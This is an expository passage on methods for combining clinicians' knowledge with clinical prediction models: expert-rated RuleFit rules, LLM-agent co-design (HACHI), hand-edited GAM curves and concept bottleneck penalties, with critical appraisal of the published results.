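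They tried combining the two sources by adding three facts to the prompt: people with an infection wake more at night, use the bathroom more, and are more likely to have had infections before. The priors shifted in the right direction, but accuracy improved only slightly because the priors from GPT-3.5, the model they used, already reflected all three facts. An unpublished observation might have made more difference. A clinician could state it in a sentence and the language model could turn it into a distribution, though someone would still have to check the distribution's width.

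## Asking clinicians to rate the rules a model has learned

Monotonicity constraints and elicited priors start from something a clinician can state, whereas expert-augmented machine learning (Gennatas and colleagues, preprint 2019, published 2020) starts from rules a model has learned. An algorithm finds simple if-then rules in patient records, and clinicians judge how dangerous each rule's group of patients sounds. They only have to recognize a dangerous combination of signs, not write the rules themselves, which is where the early expert systems failed.

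### From trees to rules

The first step is a method called RuleFit, which comes from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. It trains many small boosted trees and turns the paths through each tree into rules. One path might lead to patients who are over 75, have a systolic blood pressure below 80 and have a coma score below 10. The resulting rule equals 1 for a patient who meets all three conditions and 0 for everyone else. The model is a weighted sum of such rules:

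$$F(x) = c_0 + c_1 r_1(x) + \dots + c_K r_K(x)$$

Here $r_k(x)$ is 1 or 0, and the coefficient $c_k$ is the amount that rule $k$ adds to the patient's score.

The trees can produce thousands of rules, many of them nearly identical. RuleFit chooses among them with the lasso, a form of regression that minimizes

$$\text{error on the data} + \lambda\,(|c_1| + \dots + |c_K|)$$

Ridge regression is the same except that it penalizes the squares of the coefficients. *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) works out the difference for the simplest case, in which the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale. With $\lambda = 1$, ridge halves every coefficient, so 0.8 becomes 0.4 and 0.3 becomes 0.15. The lasso moves every coefficient 0.5 closer to zero, stopping at zero, so 0.8 becomes 0.3 and 0.3 becomes exactly 0, which drops that rule from the model. Ridge hardly ever removes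 a rule completely, because shrinking an already small coefficient barely reduces the squared penalty. Ridge amounts to giving every coefficient a normal prior centered on zero, as Penn State's *Regression Shrinkage Methods* explains.

The lasso selects rules before any clinician sees them, and it may discard some that a clinician would have wanted. Friedman and Popescu deliberately penalize rules more heavily when they cover few patients, because such rules rest on little data. The effective penalty on a rule that covers 1% of patients is about five times the penalty on one that covers half. A rule about the rare high-grade prostate cancers with low PSA might therefore never reach the survey.

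### Comparing two rankings

For each rule that survives, clinicians see the typical values and ranges of its subgroup next to those of the whole sample. They rate the subgroup's risk from 1 (much lower than the whole sample's) to 5 (much higher) without seeing how many of its patients died. The researchers average the ratings and rank the rules from lowest to highest risk, then rank them again by actual death rate. The disagreement over rule $k$ is

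$$\Delta\text{Rank}_k = \text{rank in the data} - \text{rank by clinicians}$$

A negative number means that clinicians consider the patients to be in more danger than the data suggest. (Gennatas and colleagues write the subtraction both ways round, but the signs in their results follow this version.)

A clinician who is pessimistic about every patient does not distort the ranks. But ranks exaggerate small differences when many rules have similar death rates. If 30 rules have death rates between 10% and 12%, a difference of two percentage points can move a rule 30 places.

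The researchers then refit the coefficients with a penalty that depends on the disagreement:

$$\text{error on the data} + \lambda \sum_k w_k\,|c_k|^m$$

The power $m$ is 1 for the lasso and 2 for ridge. In the "hard" version, $w_k$ is infinite for rules above some level of disagreement, which removes them, and the same for all the others. Another option is $w_k = |\Delta\text{Rank}_k|/s_k$, where $s_k$ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings. This penalizes a rule most when clinicians disagree with the data but agree with one another. The "soft" version uses ridge with

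$$w_k = 1 + \gamma\,\frac{|\Delta\text{Rank}_k|}{s_k + 4 s_{\max}}$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation for any rule and $\gamma$ controls how much the disagreement matters.

Suppose five clinicians rate two rules, and each rule has a coefficient of 0.60 before any penalty. In these invented numbers, rule B has the largest standard deviation in the survey, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$:

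| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| Average rating | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| Rank by clinicians | 100 | 100 |
| Rank in the data | 70 | 70 |
| Simple penalty, $\lvert\Delta\text{Rank}\rvert/s$ | 67 | 23 |
| Soft penalty, $w$ | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Coefficient with the soft penalty | 0.37 | 0.38 |

The simple formula penalizes rule A almost three times as heavily as rule B. The soft version penalizes them almost equally, because the added term $4s_{\max}$ limits the effect of the clinicians' agreement to 20%. A rule with no disagreement would keep a coefficient of 0.55.

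The penalty pulls a rule's coefficient toward zero, whatever risk the clinicians had in mind. If they think a group is in great danger and the data suggest it is safe, the model gives the rule less influence and relies more on the other rules, rather than raising the group's risk to match the clinicians' opinion. An elicited prior would have pulled the estimate toward the clinicians' own.

### What the disagreements revealed

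Gennatas and colleagues applied the method to MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008. From 24,508 cases with 17 features, RuleFit produced 126 rules for predicting death in the hospital. Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco each rated all 126 rules, taking 41 minutes on average. Their ratings were broadly right. When the researchers sorted the rules into five groups by how risky the clinicians judged them, the actual death rate rose from each group to the next.

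The researchers then looked at the rules with the largest disagreements. One described patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (completely unresponsive) to 15 (fully awake). Clinicians ranked these patients' risk 43 places higher than it ranked in the data. This happened because staff cannot properly assess the responses of a patient who has a breathing tube, and the database gave all such patients the lowest possible score. Of the patients who scored below 8 and had no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 patients with a tube. The pooled death rate was about 20%, which made a very low score look much less dangerous than it is in someone who is truly unresponsive.

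Papers that used the database had largely ignored this problem, and a milder form remains in MIMIC-IV, a later release. *Early pharmacologic venous thromboembolism prophylaxis and in-hospital mortality in ICU patients* reports that the verbal part of the score is still 1 for patients with a breathing tube, although a text label identifies them. A fully alert patient with a tube can therefore score at most 11.

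The second fault involved the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio means the lungs are working well, and clinicians rated patients with high ratios as low-risk, but the data showed a higher risk. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Two of the disputed rules applied to patients with ratios above about 337 and 342, just above the filled-in average. Anyone above those cutoffs must have had the test, and about 60% of tested patients were on a breathing tube, compared with about 6% of untested ones. The model was using the ratio as a sign that a patient was on a breathing tube, which was not one of its inputs. Among patients with a ratio above 337, 13% of those on a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one, so the clinicians were right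 about the physiology.

Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan with noticing the problem of filled-in oxygen ratios earlier. The problem can be found without surveying clinicians. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) describes the same fault in a model that fits a separate risk curve for each feature, where it appears on the curve at the average ratio. Editing the curve cannot fix it, because that point represents both low-risk patients with no measurement and higher-risk patients whose measured ratio is near the average. The remedy is to give missing values their own code.

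The clinicians seem to have been wrong in some of the disagreements. They underestimated the danger of high blood urea nitrogen and high bilirubin, which are signs of kidney and liver trouble and are known to predict death. They also appeared to overestimate the risk of old age. Two rules covered patients over about 74 who were mostly alert and had no recorded kidney problem, and clinicians ranked these patients' risk 44 and 48 places too high. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that being over 80 does not make death in intensive care more likely if the patient's physiology is otherwise sound.

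That conclusion may be too strong. The median oxygen ratio in both groups was 332.6, the value used to fill in missing measurements, so many of these patients had no measured ratio and were probably breathing without a tube. The clinicians could not have known this, because the survey showed the filled-in value as if it had been measured. The study also counted only deaths in the hospital, so a patient who died in a nursing home a week after discharge counted as a survivor.

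The penalty treats all of these cases alike, weakening a rule that relies on a miscoded coma score as much as a rule about bilirubin that the clinicians misjudged. Reading the disputed rules may therefore be more useful than penalizing them. A developer who discovers the coma score problem can add intubation as a feature and keep whatever was useful in the rule. Gennatas and colleagues did not test whether correcting the data this way works better than the penalty.

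### Gains on changed data

The researchers removed rules in stages, beginning with the most disputed. This lowered the AUC on held-back patients from the original database. They then tested the models on MIMIC-III, which contains the same patients with many values regenerated from the raw records, as well as new patients treated from 2008 to 2012. Removing the most disputed rules raised the AUC on both groups. Keeping only the 53 rules on which clinicians and data agreed most closely lowered it again, probably because a model with so few rules was too simple.

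With the more disputed rules removed, performance on the recoded data also leveled off with fewer training patients, about 400 compared with about 800 for the full set of rules. These figures count only the patients used to set the coefficients. RuleFit had already found the rules in about 17,000 records, so a hospital with data on only 400 patients could not have done the same.

When the researchers both trained and tested on the recoded data, the advantage disappeared. This suggests that the clinicians' ratings mainly protected the model from features of the old records that later changed. That protection is useful, but the evidence comes from a single hospital, and one of the two comparisons reused the same patients.

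This is also why a developer cannot choose the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, by the standard method of cross-validation. That method repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. If every hospital record gives intubated patients the lowest coma score, that quirk helps to predict deaths in the held-out part too, so any penalty on it makes the predictions worse. With enough data, cross-validation will therefore set $\lambda$ to zero, and the clinicians' ratings will have no effect on the model even when they are right.

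The developer needs patients from somewhere else to choose $\lambda$, and a third group to measure the final model's performance. Gennatas and colleagues recommend drawing the three groups from separate institutions. This works only if the second hospital differs in the relevant way. If it scores intubated patients by the same convention, choosing $\lambda$ on its data will also lead the developer to ignore the clinicians' ratings.

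### Taking children off the ventilator

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) tested the method at a second hospital, to predict when a child in intensive care could come off the ventilator. Doctors may have to put the breathing tube back if they remove it too early, but waiting too long exposes the child to lung injury and infection.

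The data covered 1,436 intubations of 1,092 children in two units. Every four hours, the model predicted whether the child would be off the ventilator 12 hours later and not need a new tube in the following 48 hours. RuleFit selected 46 rules from the first unit's data, and 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated them, each taking about 20 minutes. Their average ratings generally agreed with the data ($R^2 = 0.66$).

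The most disputed rule concerned children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. None of them had a successful outcome in the training data, so the model ranked them last of the 46 groups. The clinicians ranked them fourth from the top. The probability of success was 0.2 in one test set and 0.4 in the other, so the clinicians were right to doubt the zero success rate in the training data. But they may have been too optimistic. Digitale and colleagues suspect that some misread "12 hours" as meaning that the child was ready to come off the ventilator.

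Another rule shows a weakness in dividing by the standard deviation. Its two ranks differed by only 15 places, but it became the third most disputed rule because the clinicians gave such similar answers, agreeing that the rule made no difference. A rule with a difference of 22 places came seventh because opinions about it varied more. A rule about which clinicians share a lack of opinion can therefore score as more disputed than one on which they really disagree with the data.

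Digitale and colleagues refit the model in seven ways, one with a soft penalty and six without the most disputed rules:

| Model | AUC, first unit | AUC, second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Original RuleFit | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Soft penalty | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| Without 1 rule | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| Without 3 rules | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Without 5 rules | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Without 7 rules | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| Without 10 rules | 0.808 | 0.795 |
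| Without 11 rules | 0.808 | 0.796 |

Every version did slightly worse than the original at the first unit and slightly better at the second. In the main result, the model without three rules gained 0.007 at the second unit (95% interval 0.002 to 0.013). Digitale and colleagues say a gain this small is unlikely to matter clinically.

Picking the best of the seven models slightly overstates the method's benefit. The average gain is 0.005, and only three of the seven intervals exclude zero. The consistent direction of the gains is mildly reassuring, but the models share most of their rules and were all tested on the same 263 intubations, so they are not seven independent confirmations. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that they had no third hospital on which to choose a version in advance.

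It is also unclear whether the clinicians' ratings caused the gain. The original model used lasso coefficients and the new versions used ridge, so the comparison changes the fitting method as well as the set of rules. Refitting all 46 rules with ridge, and then removing three at random, would have separated the effects. Most of the improvement came from dropping the one rule with no successes in the training data, which a statistician might have questioned without a survey.

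A larger problem is that Digitale and colleagues counted "nobody tried to remove the tube" together with failed attempts, so the model mostly predicts when clinicians choose to remove it. They cite a study in which doctors removed the tube for only 66% of children who had passed a breathing test, often simply because they preferred to wait. If a team habitually waits a day too long, the data label the child as not ready on that day, and a model that learns the habit scores better.

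The surveyed clinicians came from the same two units. When they said that a group of children had a good chance of coming off the ventilator, they may have been describing physiology or their own routine, and either would raise the AUC. Some of them worked at the second unit, so although the test records were external, the survey may have given the model information about how clinicians there make decisions.

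A common difficulty with hospital data is that much of a model's accuracy may come from what doctors had already worked out about the patient. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only demographic data and records of what clinicians and hospital staff had done, such as charges for tests and treatments. With charges from the first day, the models predicted death in the hospital with an AUC of 0.89, close to published models that used full medical records.

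### Alerts for unstable patients

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians a larger role. The researchers used second-by-second heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation from 1,702 intensive care patients in Guangzhou to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure or oxygen within three hours. They extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest, which averages many separately trained decision trees, and used the lasso to reduce these to 389.

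Three experts then scored each rule for plausibility from 1 (lowest) to 3. According to the paper, the researchers removed a rule only if its average score was 1 and its accuracy was in the bottom third. This left 180 of the 389 rules. That criterion could have removed at most about 130 rules, but 209 were removed. The researchers also excluded rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and falling, which may account for the difference.

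Next, a panel of 15 experts examined the cases in which each remaining rule had raised an alert. They could change the rule's conditions or add new ones, and they settled conflicts by majority vote. A computer search then set new numerical thresholds for the revised rules. The final system raises an alert when a patient meets all the conditions of at least one rule.

Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct (precision) and the share of events that the system catches (sensitivity):

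$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

They tested the system on 4,177 patients from MIMIC-III, who had 2,529 events:

| Model | F1 | Events caught | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-revised rules | 0.53 | 1,045 | 20 minutes |
| Random forest, default threshold | 0.46 | 851 | 30 minutes |
| Random forest, threshold tuned for F1 | 0.48 | 1,109 | 40 minutes |

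A third version of the forest, tuned to a different measure, scored only 0.20. The revised rules have the best F1, but the tuned forest caught more events and did so earlier. The rules raise fewer false alarms. The reported figures imply that about three-quarters of their alerts were correct, compared with just over half for the tuned forest. Whether that is worth losing half the warning time depends on what staff can do in 20 minutes and how many false alarms they will tolerate.

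The experts may have caused this trade-off. Adding a condition to a rule makes it apply to fewer patients, so it tends to raise fewer false alarms but miss more events. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* reports the same pattern in cancer outpatients, where precision rose and sensitivity fell after researchers added an expert-suggested clause to a machine-learned alert rule. Experts may also find a rule most convincing when it describes a patient who is already visibly deteriorating, which would shorten the warning time.

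It is hard to tell how much of the higher F1 is due to the experts. On the Guangzhou test patients, the forest scored 0.48, and pruning its rules with the lasso raised the score to 0.52 before any expert was involved. The expert steps, which included the computer's new thresholds, raised it to 0.56. The experts therefore contributed at most half of the total gain on these patients, and part of that half may be due to the threshold search. These patients are also a poor final test because Wang and colleagues used them to tune the forest. For the Boston patients, the researchers report no score for the 389-rule model, so the outside comparison cannot separate the experts' contribution from the lasso's. Running the same threshold search on the 389 rules, without any expert changes, would have separated the two.

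Clinicians' judgment also shaped the outcome labels. A drop in blood pressure or oxygen counted as an event only if expert reviewers thought it called for treatment. In roughly a third of the Boston events, the records showed no treatment, but the reviewers believed there should have been some. Rules revised by one group of intensive care experts may match these labels partly because another group with similar training assigned them.

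## Redesigning the model with clinicians, round by round

Clinicians who rate learned rules or choose between two finished models cannot change the features, patients or goal that the developers started with, and some faults come from those choices. For example, changing a kidney model's coefficients will not add a missing feature for the type of operation, and a monotonicity constraint will not remove patients whose diagnosis was already in their notes. To fix such faults, clinicians need to see a draft of the model, object to it, and see another draft after the developers have addressed the objection.

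Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, organized this process into a system called HACHI. An AI agent, a language model that can run statistical software, reads clinical notes and drafts a small prediction model. A team of clinicians and data scientists reviews the draft and changes the instructions or the data. The agent then starts again.

Every feature in a HACHI model is the answer to a yes-or-no question about the notes, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. Feng and colleagues call these features concepts. The agent finds them as follows:

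1. It extracts key phrases from each patient's notes, and a regression picks out the phrases most strongly associated with the outcome.
2. Using these phrases and its general medical knowledge, it proposes a set of questions, answers them for every patient and fits a logistic regression to the answers.
3. It takes one question at a time, looks for phrases that predict what the other questions miss, and proposes replacements.
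4. It keeps the best replacement if this raises the AUC on held-back patients, then moves on to the next question.

The team reviewed each draft on a web page that showed the concepts, the agent's answers for individual patients and the patients whose outcomes the model got wrong. The review took one to two hours per round. The finished model has few enough questions that a doctor can answer them at the bedside without a language model.

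Feng and colleagues argue that better instructions at the start could not replace the rounds, because a team does not know exactly what it wants until it sees what the agent does. The neonatal nurses had similar difficulty describing their cues.

### Head injuries in children

A CT scan can reveal a brain injury in a child who has hit their head, but the radiation can cause cancer, so doctors try to scan only the children who need it. The most widely used guide is a checklist called PECARN, which misses very few injuries but leads to many unnecessary scans. A pediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists used HACHI to try to build a better guide from the notes on 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without. The children had all come to the Oakland or San Francisco Mission Bay campus of the same children's hospital.

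| Round | Concepts in the model | Main objection | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness, brain bleed, neurological event, note mentions a coma score, no seizures | Scan results and writing habits give away the answer | 0.88 (0.92 before cleaning) |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness, normal coma score at age 2 or over, convulsions, altered mental status, intact cranial nerves | A normal coma score raises the risk | 0.90 |
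| 3 | Loss of consciousness, earlier mild brain injury, swelling at the back of the head, vision changes, intact memory | Poor performance at Mission Bay | 0.90 |
| 4 | Loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma, normal gait | | 0.91 |

The first draft's AUC of 0.92 surprised the team. One of its concepts was a brain bleed, which doctors usually discover from the scan, so the model was partly predicting a diagnosis it had already been given. Half of the patients with a recorded bleed had come from another emergency department that had already scanned or diagnosed them. For others, the result appeared in notes timestamped before the scan. Another concept was whether the note mentioned a coma score at all, which describes the doctor's note-taking rather than the child's condition.

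The team removed the patients with known results, which left 304 cases, and told the agent to ask only about the patient's attributes. The first model's AUC on the cleaned data was 0.88, so the leaks had raised it by about 0.04.

In the second draft, a normal coma score in a child of two or older had a coefficient of 1.50, which multiplies the odds of a brain injury by $e^{1.50}\approx 4.5$. The clinicians expected a normal score to lower the odds. The coefficient may still reflect doctors' habits in what they write down, despite the new instructions, since a doctor who records a normal score was perhaps worried enough to check it.

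A complaint from the clinicians led the data scientists to suggest a new rule, under which the agent could keep a concept only if its coefficient had the expected sign. The expected signs came from the language model rather than the clinicians. The source hardly matters when the sign is textbook knowledge, as it is for a coma score, but a language model is unlikely to supply an expectation that clinicians have never written down.

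Requiring a yes-or-no feature's effect to have a particular sign amounts to a monotonicity constraint. A constrained boosted tree keeps a feature whose effect has the wrong sign and flattens that effect, whereas HACHI rejects the concept and searches the notes for another. This keeps the model from accumulating features that have no effect. The AUC stayed at 0.90, as one would expect under underspecification.

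Before the last round, the team compared the two campuses and found an AUC of 0.93 at Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland is a trauma center that receives more severe cases, and it had supplied three times as many patients. Loss of consciousness was a very good predictor there but not at Mission Bay, and the third model relied on it heavily, multiplying the odds by $e^{4.34}\approx 77$. The team gave the campuses equal total weight, so each Mission Bay child counted about three times as much as an Oakland child. In the new model loss of consciousness multiplied the odds by only 4.9. The AUC at Mission Bay rose to 0.86 and stayed at 0.93 at Oakland. (The January 2026 preprint of *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* gave 0.80 for Mission Bay, which the journal version in June changed to 0.86.)

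The overall AUC rose by only 0.01, so a team that watched only that number would have missed both the problem and the improvement. But Mission Bay is not an external test set, because the team trained the model partly on its patients and chose the remedy after seeing the gap. The held-out patients also become a less independent test with each round, because the team looks at the model's results on them before starting the next.

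At a threshold that catches about 90% of injuries, the final model would miss 9 of every 100 injured children and flag 19 of every 100 uninjured ones. PECARN would miss 6 and flag 44. The comparison is a little unfair to PECARN, because a language model reconstructed its items from notes, while doctors normally assess them by examining the child. The comparison is also imprecise, since the preprint's 95% interval for the share of uninjured children correctly left unflagged is 55% to 88% for the final model and 0% to 61% for PECARN.

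The team also sampled equal numbers of children with and without brain injuries, although most children who hit their heads have none. The model's probabilities would therefore be much too high in an ordinary emergency department until someone recalibrated them.

### Kidney injury after surgery

Feng and colleagues also used HACHI to predict which adults would develop acute kidney injury within seven days of general surgery. An anesthesiologist, a data analyst and two data scientists worked with the preoperative notes of 1,600 patients, half of whom developed the injury. They asked HACHI for ten concepts.

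| Round | Change | AUC, 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Default instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Surgical factors and clinician's suggestions added | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 3 | Precise definitions required, medications suggested | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The default instructions had told the agent to consider only patient characteristics. The team pointed out that the operation often matters more, and the second model included high-risk surgery, exploratory abdominal surgery and, as a protective factor, minimally invasive surgery. These additions produced most of the improvement, but much of it came from undoing a restriction in the researchers' own instructions. A list of 30 risk factors from OpenEvidence, a literature search tool for doctors, gave an AUC of 0.70 without any rounds of feedback, the same as the second model. The second model was clearly better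 only in the later period, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.67.

The team then worried that two clinicians might answer a question such as "is the surgery high-risk?" differently for the same patient. The third round therefore required examples in each question, such as an expected blood loss above 500 mL. Feng and colleagues credit the greater precision with raising the AUC to 0.73, but the AUC fell slightly in the later patients, which doesn't support their claim. Precise questions may still be useful if they make doctors' answers more consistent. Nobody has tested that yet, because a language model answered all the questions in the study.

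The clinician also suspected that the medications patients took at home would help the model's predictions. The agent considered them, but none of the ten final concepts is mainly about medication. A clinician's suggestion in HACHI can thus be dropped if the data don't support it, whereas a hard constraint applies regardless of the data.

Even the final model is weak at predicting which individual patients will have a kidney injury. At a threshold that catches 92% of these injuries, it also flags 69% of the patients who will not have one.

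### How much the clinicians added

Neither case had a control arm in which the agent went through the same number of rounds without clinicians. The closest substitute is the first draft. On the head injuries, the first draft scored 0.88 and the final model 0.91, but the patients, the weights and the selection rule also changed between the two. According to the preprint, running the agent longer on its own brought no significant improvement, so extra computing probably doesn't explain the gain.

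The data scientists might be responsible for much of the redesign. They outnumbered the emergency doctor three to one, and they suggested the rule about signs. Comparing performance between hospitals is also standard statistical practice. The objections that needed medical knowledge were mostly facts a clinician could easily state once the draft was on the screen, such as that a brain bleed shows up on the scan. HACHI seems good at getting clinicians to mention such facts at the right moment, but these two cases contain little evidence that it reaches judgment they cannot put into words.

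Both teams came from the University of California, San Francisco, which also developed HACHI. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that another team might have reached different concepts and different performance. Giving the same notes to several teams, some with clinicians and some without, would show how much the results vary between teams and whether including clinicians changes them.

### Editing risk curves by hand

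A generalized additive model, or GAM, can be changed without retraining. It resembles a logistic regression, but each feature has a curve instead of a single coefficient:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $f_j$ is the curve for feature $x_j$. If $x_1$ is temperature, $f_1$ can be high for both very low and very high temperatures. The program usually divides a feature into narrow ranges and learns one score for each, so the curve looks like a staircase. A person can look at the whole curve and change it without changing the others, because the scores are added together.

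*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets clinicians redraw these curves. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it up or down, level it, replace it with a straight line, delete its effect or make it monotone. The monotone tool applies isotonic regression to the selected part only, so a clinician can require risk to fall on one side of the normal range and rise on the other. A single monotone constraint on the whole feature does not allow this.

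A physician on the research team used the program on a model trained on data from 26,564 children to predict treatment for sepsis. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors often give these children medicine for the fever and wait to see whether it works, so treatment for sepsis starts too late to be included in the outcome the model predicts. The dip would then reflect the timing of treatment, and the model could underestimate a sick child's risk in that temperature range, so the physician leveled the curve.

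The physician wanted risk to rise with breathing rate but chose the monotone tool over a straight line, which would have erased a flat stretch in the curve. That stretch reflected how common moderately fast breathing is in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, most of whom don't need sepsis treatment. Seeing the curve let the physician express this judgment, whereas a survey about directions would have recorded only that risk rises with breathing rate.

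The physician based some edits on preference. For example, predicted risk fell at the very lowest blood pressures, and the physician raised the score there to 0.38, which multiplies the odds of sepsis by about 1.5. Only 19 of 5,000 children had readings in the lowest part of this range, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician accepted more false alarms because missing a child with sepsis is worse.

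While the user edits, GAM Changer recalculates the model's performance for all patients, for those in the selected range and for any chosen subgroup. In a pneumonia model, predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100. When the team flattened this part of the curve, overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000. The metrics for the selected range showed that the edit affected 28 patients and turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms. Another panel showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. The program records every edit with a reason and can undo it.

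Clinicians can use these figures to spot an edit's side effects, but not to settle whether the edit is right, because the figures come from the same kind of records that the model learned its mistake from. The pneumonia model also had the well-known asthma error, which the team corrected by deleting asthma's effect. Any test on the same records will make this edit look like a step backward. Deleting the effect is still better than removing asthma from the data and retraining, since the new model could learn the same error through related features such as asthma medication.

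We can learn little about clinicians from the user tests, in which seven data scientists, two of whom worked in health care, each spent about an hour editing a model of loan repayment. On average, they rated the program 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 out of 7 for enjoyment. They disagreed about the edits. Five thought one odd-looking part of a curve made sense, but two of those five "corrected" it anyway. Two physicians on the research team made the medical edits. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether other physicians would have made the same edits or whether the edited models did better at another hospital.

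In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours inspecting all 85 risk curves of a GAM that predicts whether patients will return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. They found problems in 33 curves and removed 18. Five of the removed curves concerned a blood-clotting test. The physicians noticed from the distribution of results that the hospital had changed its procedure for the test in 2019, so the old curves no longer applied.

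The AUC rose from 0.646 to 0.680 after the inspection, but the physicians' medical knowledge was probably not the reason. Five of the 18 removed curves combined two features, and the team rejected them because nobody could interpret them. The model had scored 0.681 before the developers added those five, so removing the other 13 made almost no difference to the AUC.

The team reported that its members tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they were more inclined to trust the algorithm when a curve was hard to understand. Most curves looked slightly wrong somewhere, so the decision to remove one was often arbitrary, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have chosen differently. The same could happen in HACHI's reviews. Its final head-injury model includes "head trauma", an odd predictor when nearly all the children had it. HACHI's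 team explained this by the 5% of cases in which nobody had witnessed an injury, but the concept multiplies the odds by only 1.08 and may be noise.

### Correcting a model's reasons in medical images

HACHI's models are concept bottleneck models, which first predict features that people can name and then use only those features to predict the outcome. For example, one part of an image model might estimate the shape of a cell's nucleus and the color of its granules, and a second part would use these estimates to identify the cell type. A clinician can then object to the reasons for a prediction even when the prediction is correct.

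Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such objections into training. They used clinicians' knowledge to rank how important each concept is for each diagnosis. During training, the computer removes one concept at a time and measures how far the probability of the diagnosis falls. Suppose the model gives a cell type a probability of 90%, which falls to 85% without the nucleus shape but to 40% without the granule color. If clinicians rely mainly on nucleus shape, a penalty pushes the model to depend more on it and less on granule color.

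Pang and colleagues tested their penalty with 11 concepts for white blood cells and 22 for skin conditions. It improved classification on images from other sources, which had used different preparation methods, but not on images from the source of the training data. The extubation study found a similar pattern with rules rated by clinicians. A conference reviewer objected that the comparison used only the basic type of concept bottleneck model, when newer versions perform much better. Pang and colleagues replied that the penalty could be added to those versions too, but they had not tested this.

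Most image models have no named concepts, so a clinician can only point to the part of the image that should not matter. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a pneumonia detector that relied on markers showing which hospital had taken the X-ray. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) measured a similar fault inside a chest X-ray model. The model divides each image into small patches, and components called attention heads determine how much weight each patch gets. On one X-ray, a single head gave a patch of text in the corner a weight of 0.346, 68 times the 0.0051 it would get if all patches were weighted equally. The same head focused on the corners in 123 of 200 images.

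A developer can discourage this with a penalty on the regions that a clinician has marked as irrelevant:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{error on the data} + \lambda\sum_i m_i\,a_i^2$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is in a marked region and 0 otherwise, and $a_i$ measures the model's use of that patch. If $a_i$ is the attention weight, the patch of text adds $0.346^2\approx 0.12$ to the sum, compared with about 0.00003 if all patches had equal weight. Attention is an imperfect measure because a head may attend to a patch that has little effect on the diagnosis, and if one head stops using the text, another may start. A more direct measure is how much the prediction changes when the patch changes.

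Researchers can also correct the images. In a widely used collection of skin photographs, some of the benign lesions have colored patches next to them, and models learn that a patch means "benign". *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) covers the patches with clean skin from elsewhere in the picture and reports accuracy separately for images with and without patches. The shortcut gives the right answer on every benign lesion with a patch, so a successful correction can lower accuracy on those images. Only accuracy on the images without patches can show whether the model has become better at recognizing cancer.

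## Using a clinician's judgment as an input to the model

An emergency doctor may strongly suspect a blood clot in a patient's lung without being able to say exactly why. A developer can record that suspicion and give it to the model as another feature. In a logistic regression, this adds a term $\gamma z$, where $z$ is 1 if the doctor suspects a clot and 0 if not. Training sets the weight $\gamma$ from past patients' outcomes. If doctors' suspicions are mostly noise, or only repeat the other features, $\gamma$ ends up near zero. Nobody has to explain the judgment, and unlike with an elicited prior, the doctor's confidence does not set its weight.

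### Opinions as items in a score

Emergency departments use the Wells score to decide how to test for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. A patient gets 3 points if the doctor thinks an embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. Signs of a clot in a leg also add 3 points. A fast heart rate, recent surgery or immobility, and an earlier clot add 1.5 each, and coughing up blood and cancer add 1 each. Patients with more than 4 points usually go straight to a scan. The others first have a blood test, which can rule out a clot.

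The Palliative Prognostic Score estimates whether a patient with advanced cancer will live another 30 days. The doctor predicts how many weeks the patient has left. A prediction of one or two weeks adds 8.5 points to the score. Longer predictions add fewer points, in steps down to 0 for more than twelve weeks. Breathlessness, poor appetite, very limited activity and two abnormal blood counts can together add up to 9 more points.

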